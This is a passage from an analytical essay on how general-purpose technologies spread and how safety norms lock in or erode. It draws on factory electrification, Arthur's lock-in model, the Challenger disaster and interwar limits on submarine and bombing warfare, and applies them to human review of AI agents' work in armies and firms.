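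If this is right, a general-purpose technology has many overlapping formative periods. An army could settle its rules for AI agents in logistics while still arguing about agents in intelligence, and a precaution that works in one field may never spread to the other.

Civilian industry can also settle questions that officers think are theirs to decide. Until 1898 the U.S. Army preferred direct current for its electrical projects, even as commercial utilities were moving to alternating current. Separate systems were expensive, and the Army eventually adopted the civilian standard. It also struggled to keep people who understood the equipment, since an electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month and a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

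### Why factories were slow to benefit from electric motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the slow electrification of American factories to explain why productivity statistics barely moved in the 1980s even though firms were buying computers. Inventors had the light bulb by 1879. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts from David's article that at the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories.

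*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives the engineering history. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected them to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire building. Turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

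The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. A mill could now draw power from a distant waterfall, but its machines still stood in the same rows. Factories also had little money to save on energy, because fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost. A factory that cut its coal use by a quarter would have lowered its total costs by less than 1%.

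The larger gains came from changing the layout. In the 1890s some manufacturers began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. A few went further and put a motor on every machine. This often required five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its machine's maximum load, whereas the machines in a group rarely all needed full power at the same moment. But managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been and stop one machine without stopping the others. Manufacturers commonly reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. (They were reporting to meetings of engineers who liked electric drive, so the true average was probably lower.)

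Electric motors supplied under 5% of factory drive capacity in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and about 78% in 1929. The first factory motor dates from about 1883, so motors took more than three decades to reach half of capacity. Some engineers still defended group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine turned its old shafts with an electric motor until 1962.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay in electrifying factories to old plants that still worked, which made replacing them unprofitable. Power from utilities also became much cheaper after about 1914. When firms built new plants in the 1920s, manufacturing productivity (output relative to both labor and capital) grew by more than 5% a year, after three decades at less than 1%. Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe had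 ended, wages had risen sharply, and employers had new reasons to train and keep their workers.

One gain was safety. The belts between floors had run through holes that let fire spread, and careful owners had enclosed them in expensive towers. Wires needed no such holes, so a factory with electric drive could do without the towers and put dangerous work in fireproof rooms. Insurers often lowered its premiums. Owners who replaced only the engine still had the holes and still needed the towers.

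### The productivity J-curve

Economists now call this kind of delay a productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 1,000 units a week, and it takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around a new technology. Output falls to 900 units while the firm still pays 100 people, so measured productivity drops by a tenth. The firm is investing in new routines and skills, but its accounts mostly don't list these as assets. If the redesign succeeds and the same 100 people later make 1,200 units, productivity appears to leap because the statistics left out the earlier investment. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

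The J-curve is a plausible account of electricity and computers, but it is easy to misuse. In its early years, a technology that will transform a firm may look just like one that is wasting money, so disappointing early results are not evidence of later success.

The dip also puts safety norms at risk, because a firm with high costs and few gains may be tempted to stop paying people to check an AI agent's work.

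### Is it better to invent a technology or to spread it?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding extends the argument from armies to whole economies. He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals do, rather than by dominating the newest industries, as many scholars believe. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, helped by the spread of machine tools across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely in the United States. Ding thinks a country most needs a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to particular jobs.

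If this also holds for armed forces, an army with a mediocre agent and thousands of soldiers who understand it could do better than one with the best agent and a small expert office. That would also be fairly good for safety, since people who can adapt an agent to a new job are more likely to notice when it is doing that job badly.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on the book, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly accept Ding's history but doubt how much it helps anyone plan. Daniel Drezner mainly objects that Ding offers no way to recognize a general-purpose technology in advance. Without one, a government cannot know in time which engineers to train. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding tends to judge institutions good because the technology spread, when his theory should predict which institutions will succeed. Ding replies that the form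 of technical education has changed, from night lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees, but its function has stayed the same. This only partly answers Wei and Solingen, because a government still has to choose a form of education.

Drezner's criticism is probably weaker for AI than for most technologies. AI is already used in writing software, mathematics and military planning, so calling it general-purpose no longer depends much on hindsight. Wei and Solingen also raise the harder question of whether AI might replace workers so quickly that its self-replication becomes the main driver of diffusion. The supply of engineers would then matter much less than it did for electricity.

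### How fast will AI agents spread?

Ding and Dafoe suggested in 2023 that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for a slow pace. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, divides the path from invention to social effect into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model does not remove the limits on later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. In the original 2025 essay, which *Lab vs. Life* quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor expected transformative effects "on the timescale of decades".

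Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) have since applied the argument to programming, the occupation where AI is furthest along. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* describes the job as a sandwich of deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone will not overcome the obstacles in the other two. A brigade's logistics work has a similar structure. An agent can draft a resupply request in seconds, but somebody still has to decide which battalion gets the fuel first, and trucks still have to carry it.

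The other side expects agents to do much of the adapting themselves. An agent can read a firm's files, write the software that connects it to the firm's systems and propose a new way of organizing the work, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, describes this as the belief that highly capable systems could solve "their own deployment bottlenecks". On this view, competition between firms and between states would speed up adaptation further, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide.

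Recent events in software favor this side. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026). *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes Newport's survey last winter of more than 300 developers, most of whom had moved from writing code to instructing agents. Working methods changed across much of the profession in a few months, far faster than the three decades that factories took. The agents have kept improving since then.

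A common reply is that much of what an organization knows exists only in its employees' heads, where an agent cannot read it. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a 2026 forum post, accepts that coding agents have made a step change but lists the bottlenecks that remain. One reader responded by imagining a software team that loses all but one of its dozen engineers. The company would hire replacements and have the remaining engineer teach them, and the reader argued that nobody would call this impossible. That seems right about knowledge, and agents have an added advantage because once one copy has learned the job, others can use its notes. The argument is less persuasive about authority, because a new engineer can be held responsible for a mistake, and a firm's lawyers may not accept an agent as a substitute.

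Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about whether programmers will lose their jobs, while Newport's survey is about how programmers work. Agents could take over writing code without replacing the people who direct them. Many people can also use a technology for only a small share of their work. Narayanan has cited figures, now old, showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

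Self-reports are also a poor guide. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomized trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used early-2025 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools predate the improvement Karpathy describes, so the trial is weak evidence about today's agents, but it is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of their own speed.

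Sarma and colleagues doubt that ordinary adoption and productivity figures will settle the dispute, because fast uptake with little economic effect is consistent with both slow integration and the early part of a J-curve. A better test would measure how long established organizations take to get each new generation of agents into routine use, and how many staff hours that requires. If agents can install themselves, both figures should fall as the agents improve, even in hospitals and ministries. If organizations determine the speed, better agents should make little difference, and most of the delay should come from approvals, contracts and retraining. Given the METR result, researchers would need to take the hours from work records rather than staff estimates. Software faces few regulatory barriers, so slow adoption there would have been strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, but fast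 adoption there is weaker evidence about other fields.

Both forecasts depend on what happens to safety norms, because many of the barriers that slow adoption are precautions. A rule that an officer must read each resupply request limits how fast agents can spread through a headquarters, and so do security reviews and trial periods. Agents might spread quickly because they have become good enough to pass these checks or because organizations have dropped the checks, and a graph of adoption would look the same either way. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as a prescription as well as a prediction, and they want many of the limits on AI to lie outside the systems. The slow adoption they predict therefore depends partly on people choosing to keep those limits.

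### How AI agents differ from tanks

Private companies design AI agents mainly for civilian customers. Daniels noted that this makes Admiral Moffett's bureau a weaker precedent. The U.S. Army's change to alternating current is probably a better one. Suppliers will build some precautions into the product, and officers may come to depend on limits they never debated and the supplier can change.

Suppliers also update agents every few months, sometimes without the user doing anything, whereas a lesson from the *Langley* in 1926 was still useful years later. Like the British tank advocates, supporters of AI agents will always have an excuse for a failed trial. They can say the next version will fix the problem, and they will often be right. So repeated trials may do less to settle arguments than they did for carriers, and Kuo's warning about reformers who dismiss bad results becomes more relevant.

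Agents cost little to copy, which weakens Horowitz's lesson from aircraft carriers that expense keeps most forces from adopting an innovation. Running an agent takes computing power, but a force that has one working agent can give it to every brigade within days. Any flaw in the agent is copied too, so every headquarters could make the same error before anyone had written a rule against it. Trained people, however, remain as scarce as they were when the Army was losing its electricians to industry.

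Finally, an agent can act on its own, while a tank does nothing without its crew. Armies changed how they used tanks by changing what they taught, rewarded and expected of people. The theories of Rosen and Kier both depend on this, since they hold that a precaution survives because officers' careers or professional values support it. An agent has no career, and its habits come from its supplier's training and the user's instructions and permissions. For work that agents do alone, those theories can explain only the behavior of the people who set the permissions. Ding and Dafoe also list autonomy among the ways some AI systems differ from electricity. Autonomy weakens the main lesson of the factories too, which is that reorganization takes decades because people have to work out the new layout themselves.

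## When does an early choice become hard to reverse?

Suppliers replace AI agents every few months, but the working habits that an organization forms around its first agents may last much longer. Lock-in means that an early choice has become too hard to reverse, even if people know of a better one.

Railways are a familiar example. George Stephenson gained his early engineering experience on a coal tramway near Newcastle whose rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he kept that gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, most engineers have since favored a wider gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's. New lines nearly always used the gauge of the lines they connected to, regardless of what their engineers preferred.

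### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how lock-in can happen even when everyone chooses sensibly. The model is best known from a 1989 article, but Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already described it in full. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Each must choose on arrival, because the old equipment has worn out, and then keeps that choice for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so the payoff from each rises with the number of people who have already chosen it:

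payoff = v + r × n

Here v is the technology's value to this adopter if nobody else has chosen it, n is the number of earlier adopters, and r is the value each of them adds. The two kinds of adopter differ in v and may differ in r.

Someone who naturally prefers B will still choose A if A is far enough ahead. Writing v(A) and v(B) for that person's two starting values, the condition is:

n(A) − n(B) > (v(B) − v(A)) / r

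Once A's lead passes this point, both kinds of adopter choose A. Each new arrival then lengthens the lead, so no later adopter has a reason to choose B. B wins in the same way if its lead grows large enough to attract the people who prefer A. Before either technology gets that far ahead, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Arthur proves that one technology will eventually take over if adopters keep arriving, but even an observer who knows everyone's preferences can't predict which one.

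An early choice becomes hard to reverse only if a technology's payoffs keep rising as more people adopt it. If the benefits of experience run out early enough, two competing technologies can share the market. They also share it when a technology gets worse with adoption, as with hydroelectric dams, where builders use up the best sites first.

### An illustration with AI agents

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the headquarters in an army choose, one after another, how to run a logistics agent. Under the checked method, an officer reads every resupply request before it goes out. Under the unchecked method, which is cheaper, the agent sends its own requests and officers read only the ones it flags.

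Busy headquarters value the unchecked method at 20 points and the checked method at 15. Cautious headquarters value them the other way round. Each adopter makes its method worth 2 points more to every later headquarters, which can borrow its procedures, trained staff and software fixes. A cautious headquarters therefore gives up checking once the unchecked method has three more adopters than the checked one, because the 6 points they add outweigh its 5-point preference for checking. A busy headquarters takes up checking once the checked method leads by three adopters.

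The table shows what happens when the same six headquarters, three busy and three cautious, choose in different orders.

| Order of arrival | What they choose | Position after six choices |
|---|---|---|
| Three busy, then three cautious | All six choose unchecked | Locked in to unchecked |
| Three cautious, then three busy | All six choose checked | Locked in to checked |
| Busy and cautious alternately | Three choose each method | Still open |

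If busy and cautious headquarters are equally likely to arrive next, each method wins half the time. A stronger preference among the cautious ones helps the checked method only slightly. If they value the unchecked method at only 11 points, they adopt it only once it leads by five, and the checked method wins five times in eight.

The mix of adopters has a larger effect. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note, gives a formula for when one kind of adopter is more common. If 60% of arrivals are busy and the payoffs stay as they were originally, the unchecked method wins about 77% of the time. It still wins about 73% of the time against the more determined cautious headquarters.

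The example also shows why it is easier to intervene early. When the unchecked method's lead reaches three, a cautious headquarters prefers it by only one point, so a small incentive would keep that headquarters checking. At a lead of ten, the incentive would have to make up 15 points. Arthur draws the same conclusion about subsidies. Small ones do nothing after lock-in, and large ones may simply drive out the dominant technology.

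The payoffs in this example are those of the headquarters, and a battalion that runs out of fuel because of a bad request has no say in the choice.

### Is harmful lock-in rare?

Neither method in the illustration is better for everyone, but Arthur's 1989 article also includes a case in which identical adopters all end up with the worse option. Technology A is worth 10 to each adopter at first and 1 more after every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 at first and 3 more after every ten. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and nobody ever chooses B. Over 100 adopters, A is worth a total of 1,450, but B would have been worth 1,750. Checking an agent's work could resemble B, since it would be slow and expensive until the army had trained reviewers and learned which errors to look for.

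The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that harmful lock-in of this kind should be rare. They accept that early choices often persist, but say that some are harmless and others are mistakes that nobody could have recognized at the time. Economists would be troubled by a mistake that people could have recognized and corrected at a reasonable cost, but didn't. For this to happen in Arthur's case, somebody must know that B is better and fail to profit from it. The owner of B could profit by selling it cheaply to early adopters and raising the price later. Adopters who expected a hundred others to follow could also work out that B was the better choice.

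Their main example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had a head start of about two years in the United States. The rival VHS format, which used a larger cassette that recorded for longer, went on sale there in 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. Betamax's early lead therefore did not protect it from a format that most consumers preferred.

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Their *Path Dependence* (1998) traces most claims for the rival Dvorak layout to its inventor, August Dvorak, who also supervised the U.S. Navy study that favored it. Puffert, who defends the idea of lock-in, estimates that QWERTY is somewhat less efficient but agrees that switching would not be worthwhile.

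The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined the problem so narrowly that no case would qualify. If everyone would be better off after paying all the costs of a change, rational people would already have made it, so the absence of such cases proves little. David uses "lock-in" for any stable state, good or bad, that people leave only after an outside shock. He also points out that the cost of escaping a bad choice may have been avoidable at the start, a loss that economists miss if they ask only whether switching is worthwhile today.

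British coal wagons are probably the best evidence for David's side. They stayed small long after larger ones had become practical. Many belonged to the mines, and regulations required the railways either to carry even outdated wagons at set rates or to compensate their owners. The small wagons remained until the government nationalized the mines and railways after the Second World War. Puffert cites an estimate by the historian Scott that modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Another historian, Van Vleck, argued that the small wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries, so historians dispute the size of the loss.

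Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case about consumer goods, where a company can profit by offering something better. They concede that their argument is weaker outside markets, including where the state or the military controls the proceeds, and that poor arrangements there "might have considerable permanence". A captain who knows the checked method is better cannot buy out the headquarters that use the other one. A firm has more reason to correct its mistakes, but mainly when it bears the losses itself.

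### What holds a doctrine in place

In Arthur's model, only rising payoffs hold a choice in place. Several things usually hold an organization's doctrine in place, and training is perhaps the most important. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares the channels and codes that an organization's members use to communicate to long-lived capital equipment. An army that has taught thousands of officers one procedure has made an investment of this kind, and it gains little by retraining only a few of them. David also stresses shared expectations. If the staff at a supply depot assume that an officer has read every request, they will probably not check the requests again, and they may keep assuming this after the officer has stopped reading them.

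When people build careers on a doctrine, it gains defenders, as Rosen's theory of promotion predicts. Equipment contracts can keep a doctrine in place even when nobody wants to defend it. The railways had good reason to scrap the coal wagons, but the wagon owners' rights stood in the way. Likewise, an army might sign a long contract for an AI agent that has no screen where an officer can approve requests, then find that it must pay for a new contract to add one.

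Technical standards outlast the equipment first built to them because each replacement has to fit what is already in use. No track or carriage from Stephenson's time is still in use, but his gauge is. Spain has kept a different gauge from France partly because changing it would cost an estimated $5 billion. If the standards that suppliers are now writing for AI agents leave no place for human approval, adding one later could be similarly hard.

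A law can lock in a choice before either option has a lead. When Congress assigned American tanks to the infantry in 1920, officers had barely begun to compare the alternatives. Legislators can repeal a law, but they have to find the time and the votes, and the military branch that benefits from it will usually object.

### Why organizations copy each other

Adopters in Arthur's model follow the majority because its choice has become better for them. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields*, a reprint of a 1983 article, argue that organizations also copy each other even when copying does not make them more efficient, and identify three sources of this behavior.

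Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* gives the example of WNET, a New York public television station that depended on government money. After the Reagan administration cut its funding, the station was under pressure to organize itself in ways that wouldn't upset its critics in Washington. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works copy an organization that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training tend to bring the same ideas to every employer.

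Coercive, mimetic and normative pressures could all affect how armies and firms supervise AI agents. A ministry might require a human approver, a headquarters unsure what to do might copy the brigade with the best reputation, and graduates of the same staff course might set up their agents in the same way. Researchers have found more consistent evidence for mimetic pressure, the pressure to copy others, than for the other two, and uncertainty about what agents can do is likely to strengthen it.

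This kind of imitation also weakens Liebowitz and Margolis's objection. They expect someone to notice a bad standard and profit from replacing it. But if organizations adopt a practice because it looks respectable, they may never measure whether it works. A rule that officers must approve every request could spread to every headquarters this way without anyone finding out whether the officers catch errors.

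### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about when to regulate. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

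The headquarters in the illustration face the same difficulty. After the first few choices, a commander could keep the checked method in use with a small incentive, but the agents would not yet have sent enough requests to show how often they make serious mistakes. Once there was enough evidence, the commander would need an incentive many times larger.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, which means looking for errors early and keeping alternatives available. An army could do this by requiring some headquarters to keep checking every request, even if the unchecked method looks cheaper. It could then compare the two methods, and it would still have officers who knew how to check requests. The extra checking would cost money every year, and the officers doing it would probably complain.

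The dilemma is easy to overstate. People can learn some things early by testing, as the players at Newport did when the U.S. Navy had only one small carrier. Late control can also succeed. Governments took lead out of petrol, although most began only after leaded petrol had been in use for about half a century.

### How a norm disappears without a decision

An organization can also lose a safety norm without anyone choosing to abandon it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the classic account of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

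The original design did not allow for any damage to these rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They calculated that a ring could lose more material and still work, and classified the risk as acceptable. When later flights brought more damage, they analyzed it and accepted that too. They gradually came to treat damage that the design had ruled out as normal, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

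The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and the forecast was far below that. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures, and they documented and reviewed each step. The schedule and the budget influenced what seemed reasonable to them, but she disagrees with the many people who concluded that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. So stricter compliance with the procedures would not necessarily have saved the crew.

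The earlier successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle mission. If every mission had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, the first 24 would still have had about a 38% chance of all being completed safely.

Vaughan's account starts from a disaster, so it cannot show how often normalized deviance leads to one. Engineers regularly accept small departures from a design, and they are usually right to. But the reforms after *Challenger* evidently did not end normalized deviance at NASA, which lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 after managers came to treat foam striking the vehicle as a routine maintenance problem.

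The rule that an officer must read each of an agent's requests could erode in the same way. During a busy week, a headquarters might let small fuel orders go out unread. If nothing goes wrong, it might raise the size limit and later add ammunition. After a year, officers might be reading one request in twenty, although the manual still requires them to read every one. Even if the agent makes one serious error in every thousand requests, there is about a 67% chance that 400 unread requests will contain no serious errors. Practice changes only slightly from month to month, so an inspector has to compare it with the original rule to see how far it has moved.

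### When lock-in protects a good rule

Arthur introduces lock-in with an island where drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers keep to one side, the rest follow, and nobody has to argue for the rule again. Lock-in keeps this precaution in place, and it can do the same for precautions with AI agents. In the illustration, the checked method wins as often as the unchecked one. When the checked method wins, busy headquarters adopt it because it has become the better choice for them.

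People who want a precaution to last should therefore try to design it so that it becomes more useful as more organizations adopt it. A shared record of agents' mistakes would do this, because every headquarters that contributed to it would help the others know what to look for. A common training course for reviewers would also do this.

A locked-in precaution can outlive its usefulness, as the French army's methodical battle did. It may also be less secure than it looks, since wars have ended restraints that seemed settled. Arthur assumes that adopters never change their choice, which is more realistic for the unchecked method than for the checked one. A headquarters can stop checking its agent's requests in an afternoon, but to start again it must find officers, train them and persuade a busy commander to spare them. A safety norm probably needs the support of a law, a contract or a career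 path to last as long as a shortcut would without any of them.

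## When have limits on a new weapon survived its adoption?

Between the world wars, governments tried to limit three weapons that had frightened people in the first. Submarines were not to sink merchant ships without warning, aircraft were not to bomb civilians, and nobody was to use poison gas. By 1942 the limits on submarines and bombing had collapsed, but the limit on gas held, at least between the major powers in Europe.

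In *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1995) attributes the difference to military culture, meaning a service's shared assumptions about the proper way to fight. Drawing on German, British, American and Soviet documents, he argues that these cultures shaped what governments wanted. If a forbidden use of a weapon suited a service's culture, officers prepared for it, and political leaders later found it ready and tempting. If it didn't, the service neglected it, and leaders who asked about it heard mostly about the difficulties.

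In a 1997 article, *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro tested this explanation against another, that stronger rules produce more restraint. He judged a rule strong if it was specific, long-standing and widely accepted. By this measure the submarine rules were the strongest and the bombing rules the weakest, so countries should have shown the most restraint in submarine warfare. But Germany began dropping the submarine rules within weeks of the start of the war. Legro concluded that culture predicted restraint better than the strength of the rule did.

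The claim resembles Kier's theory of doctrine and has the same weakness, because a scholar can easily infer an army's culture from what the army later did. Legro tries to avoid this by looking at prewar plans, training and exercises.

### Submarines and the London Protocol

The submarine rules were unusually clear. Five naval powers, including Britain and the United States, had agreed to them in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and confirmed them in a protocol of November 1936, which Germany soon joined. According to the text on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site, submarines had to obey the same law as surface ships. A captain could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was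 near.

A submarine could rarely meet these conditions. It had no room for prisoners, and a single gun could sink it on the surface. A 1932 article from the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that a submarine was not safe even for its own crew, and that only its torpedoes made it a serious threat. In 1935 Hyman Rickover, then a junior American officer, predicted that governments would ignore the treaty because it gave armed merchant ships the same protection as unarmed ones.

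Enforcement was weak as well. A treaty signed in Washington in 1922 would have let courts punish offending captains as if for piracy, but it never took effect. Dönitz's lawyer argued at Nuremberg that the 1930 treaty had deliberately left out criminal prosecution, according to a transcript published by Harvard Law School.

Germany abandoned the rules in steps. The table is based on the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment on Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, as reproduced by the French history site PHDN.

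| Date | German order or warning |
|---|---|
| 21 September 1939 | Attack any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel |
| 17 October 1939 | Attack all enemy merchant ships without warning |
| 24 November 1939 | Tell neutral countries that their ships are no longer safe near the British Isles and the French coast |
| 1 January 1940 | Attack Greek merchant ships around the British Isles, and ships of any nationality in part of the Bristol Channel |
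| 6 January 1940 | Attack all ships without restriction in a defined area of the North Sea |
| 18 January 1940 | Sink ships without warning near enemy coasts wherever a mine could plausibly take the blame, sparing American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships |

The whole process took about four months. The last order suggests that the rule still constrained the German navy somewhat, since the navy would not have bothered to blame mines if it could have broken the rule openly without consequences.

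British actions made the early steps easier to justify. The Admiralty armed merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October 1939 that they had orders to ram submarines. These were sensible precautions for the crews, but they also made merchant ships part of the navy's warning system. The protocol was written for ships that did none of these things.

Legro's explanation fits Germany and Britain fairly well. Dönitz had trained his crews to attack convoys, and the German surface fleet was too small to threaten Britain in any other way. The Royal Navy saw submarines mainly as a danger to its own ships and had twice proposed abolishing them. It kept to the rules for months after Germany began breaking them, but Britain also gave up less by doing so, because Germany had much less merchant shipping within reach.

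The United States is a harder case for Legro. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. The American submarine force had not prepared for this. Wisecup (2010), in *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Ira Holwitt's book on the decision, explains that commanders had trained to attack fast, armored warships. Many believed that anyone who torpedoed a merchant ship without warning would be hunted down as a pirate. Very few of the tactics they later used against merchant ships existed before the war.

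The rule had shaped training for a decade and suited the Navy's preference for fleet battles, but the Navy abandoned it in an afternoon. American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant shipping Japan lost.

The order came quickly because a few officers had quietly prepared it. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, another review of the book, traces these preparations to December 1940, when a new war plan let fleet commanders close whole areas to merchant ships. In February 1941 Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, to assume that Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas. In March the Naval War College recommended unrestricted warfare. The General Board, a panel of senior admirals, rejected the idea, but Stark kept the report. He also avoided asking the State Department, which he knew would refuse.

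Holwitt found no document showing that Stark discussed the order with the secretary of the Navy or President Roosevelt, and concluded that the officers had bypassed civilian control. HistoryNet's reviewer doubts this, because Roosevelt followed naval affairs closely and liked to keep sensitive decisions off paper. Either way, the officials most likely to defend the rule had no part in the decision.

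After the war the tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the protocol by ordering his crews to sink neutral ships in the danger zones and not to rescue survivors, but it did not base his sentence on these breaches. According to PHDN's text, the judges cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had fought the same way from its first day in the war. The protocol was never repealed, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists it as still in force, with 53 parties.

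### Britain's path to area bombing

The limits on bombing were vaguer from the start. Experts drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1922 and 1923, but no state ratified them, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, admitted to the House of Commons that the existing laws of war did "not entirely meet the case". Airminded's *Debating bombing and foreign intervention* quotes the three principles he offered: deliberate attacks on civilians were illegal, airmen had to aim at identifiable military objectives, and they had to take "reasonable care" not to hit civilians nearby. Hansard (1939), the record of parliamentary debates, reports that the League of Nations Assembly adopted much the same principles in 1938 at Britain's suggestion, with 49 states represented.

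Britain began the Second World War with bombing orders stricter than its lawyers thought necessary. Its forces could bomb only military objectives in the narrowest sense, even if the enemy bombed indiscriminately. Prudence was a large part of the reason. The government wanted American sympathy and believed the German air force was stronger than its own, so it had little to gain from starting a contest in bombing cities.

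Britain gradually abandoned these limits over about two years. On 15 May 1940, the day after German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam, the War Cabinet allowed attacks on industry in the Ruhr. That summer the Air Ministry named industrial regions as targets in a directive to Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, but warned that night bombing must never "degenerate into mere indiscriminate action" (quoted in Weapons and Warfare). In December, after months of German raids on British cities, the RAF attacked Mannheim. In *Morality of British area bombing*, an interview with Laurence Rees, the historian Tami Biddle calls this the first time the British targeted a city itself.

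After the Butt Report, the British directive of February 1942 made civilian morale the main target of bombing. According to *Area bombing*, the British government would have considered such an instruction illegal before the war.

Legro's explanation has a lot in its favor here. Between the wars, RAF leaders had taught that bombing would break an enemy's will, and nobody inside the service had the job of defending the limits. The RAF did have lawyers, but they handled courts-martial and inquiries and did not advise on operations. The German air force had prepared more for supporting the army, and Hitler reserved the decision to bomb London for himself until September 1940. (That restraint did not help Warsaw, which German aircraft had bombed heavily a year earlier.)

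But Britain also had few other ways to attack Germany after the fall of France. Biddle stresses that the British had been under attack themselves and felt they were barely holding on. A service with a different culture might have made the same choice in that position.

American airmen provide a partial test of Legro's theory, because they had taught precision attacks on factories for about a decade. In March 1945, after high-altitude raids on Japanese industry had mostly missed, their culture of precision did not stop them from burning about 16 square miles of Tokyo in one night and killing perhaps 100,000 people. Legro could reply that precision was only a method, and that the airmen cared more about showing that bombing could win a war. That may be true, but the theory is then harder to test, because analysts must decide which part of a culture counts.

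Part of the limit survived. By late 1942 the Air Staff's rules for protecting civilians no longer covered Germany, Italy or Japan, but they still applied in occupied countries such as France. Allied commanders had to argue over French targets in a way they no longer did over German ones, though bombing still killed tens of thousands of French civilians. Britain had a political reason to care about these deaths, and the exiled Free French could complain about them.

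### Why nobody used gas in Europe

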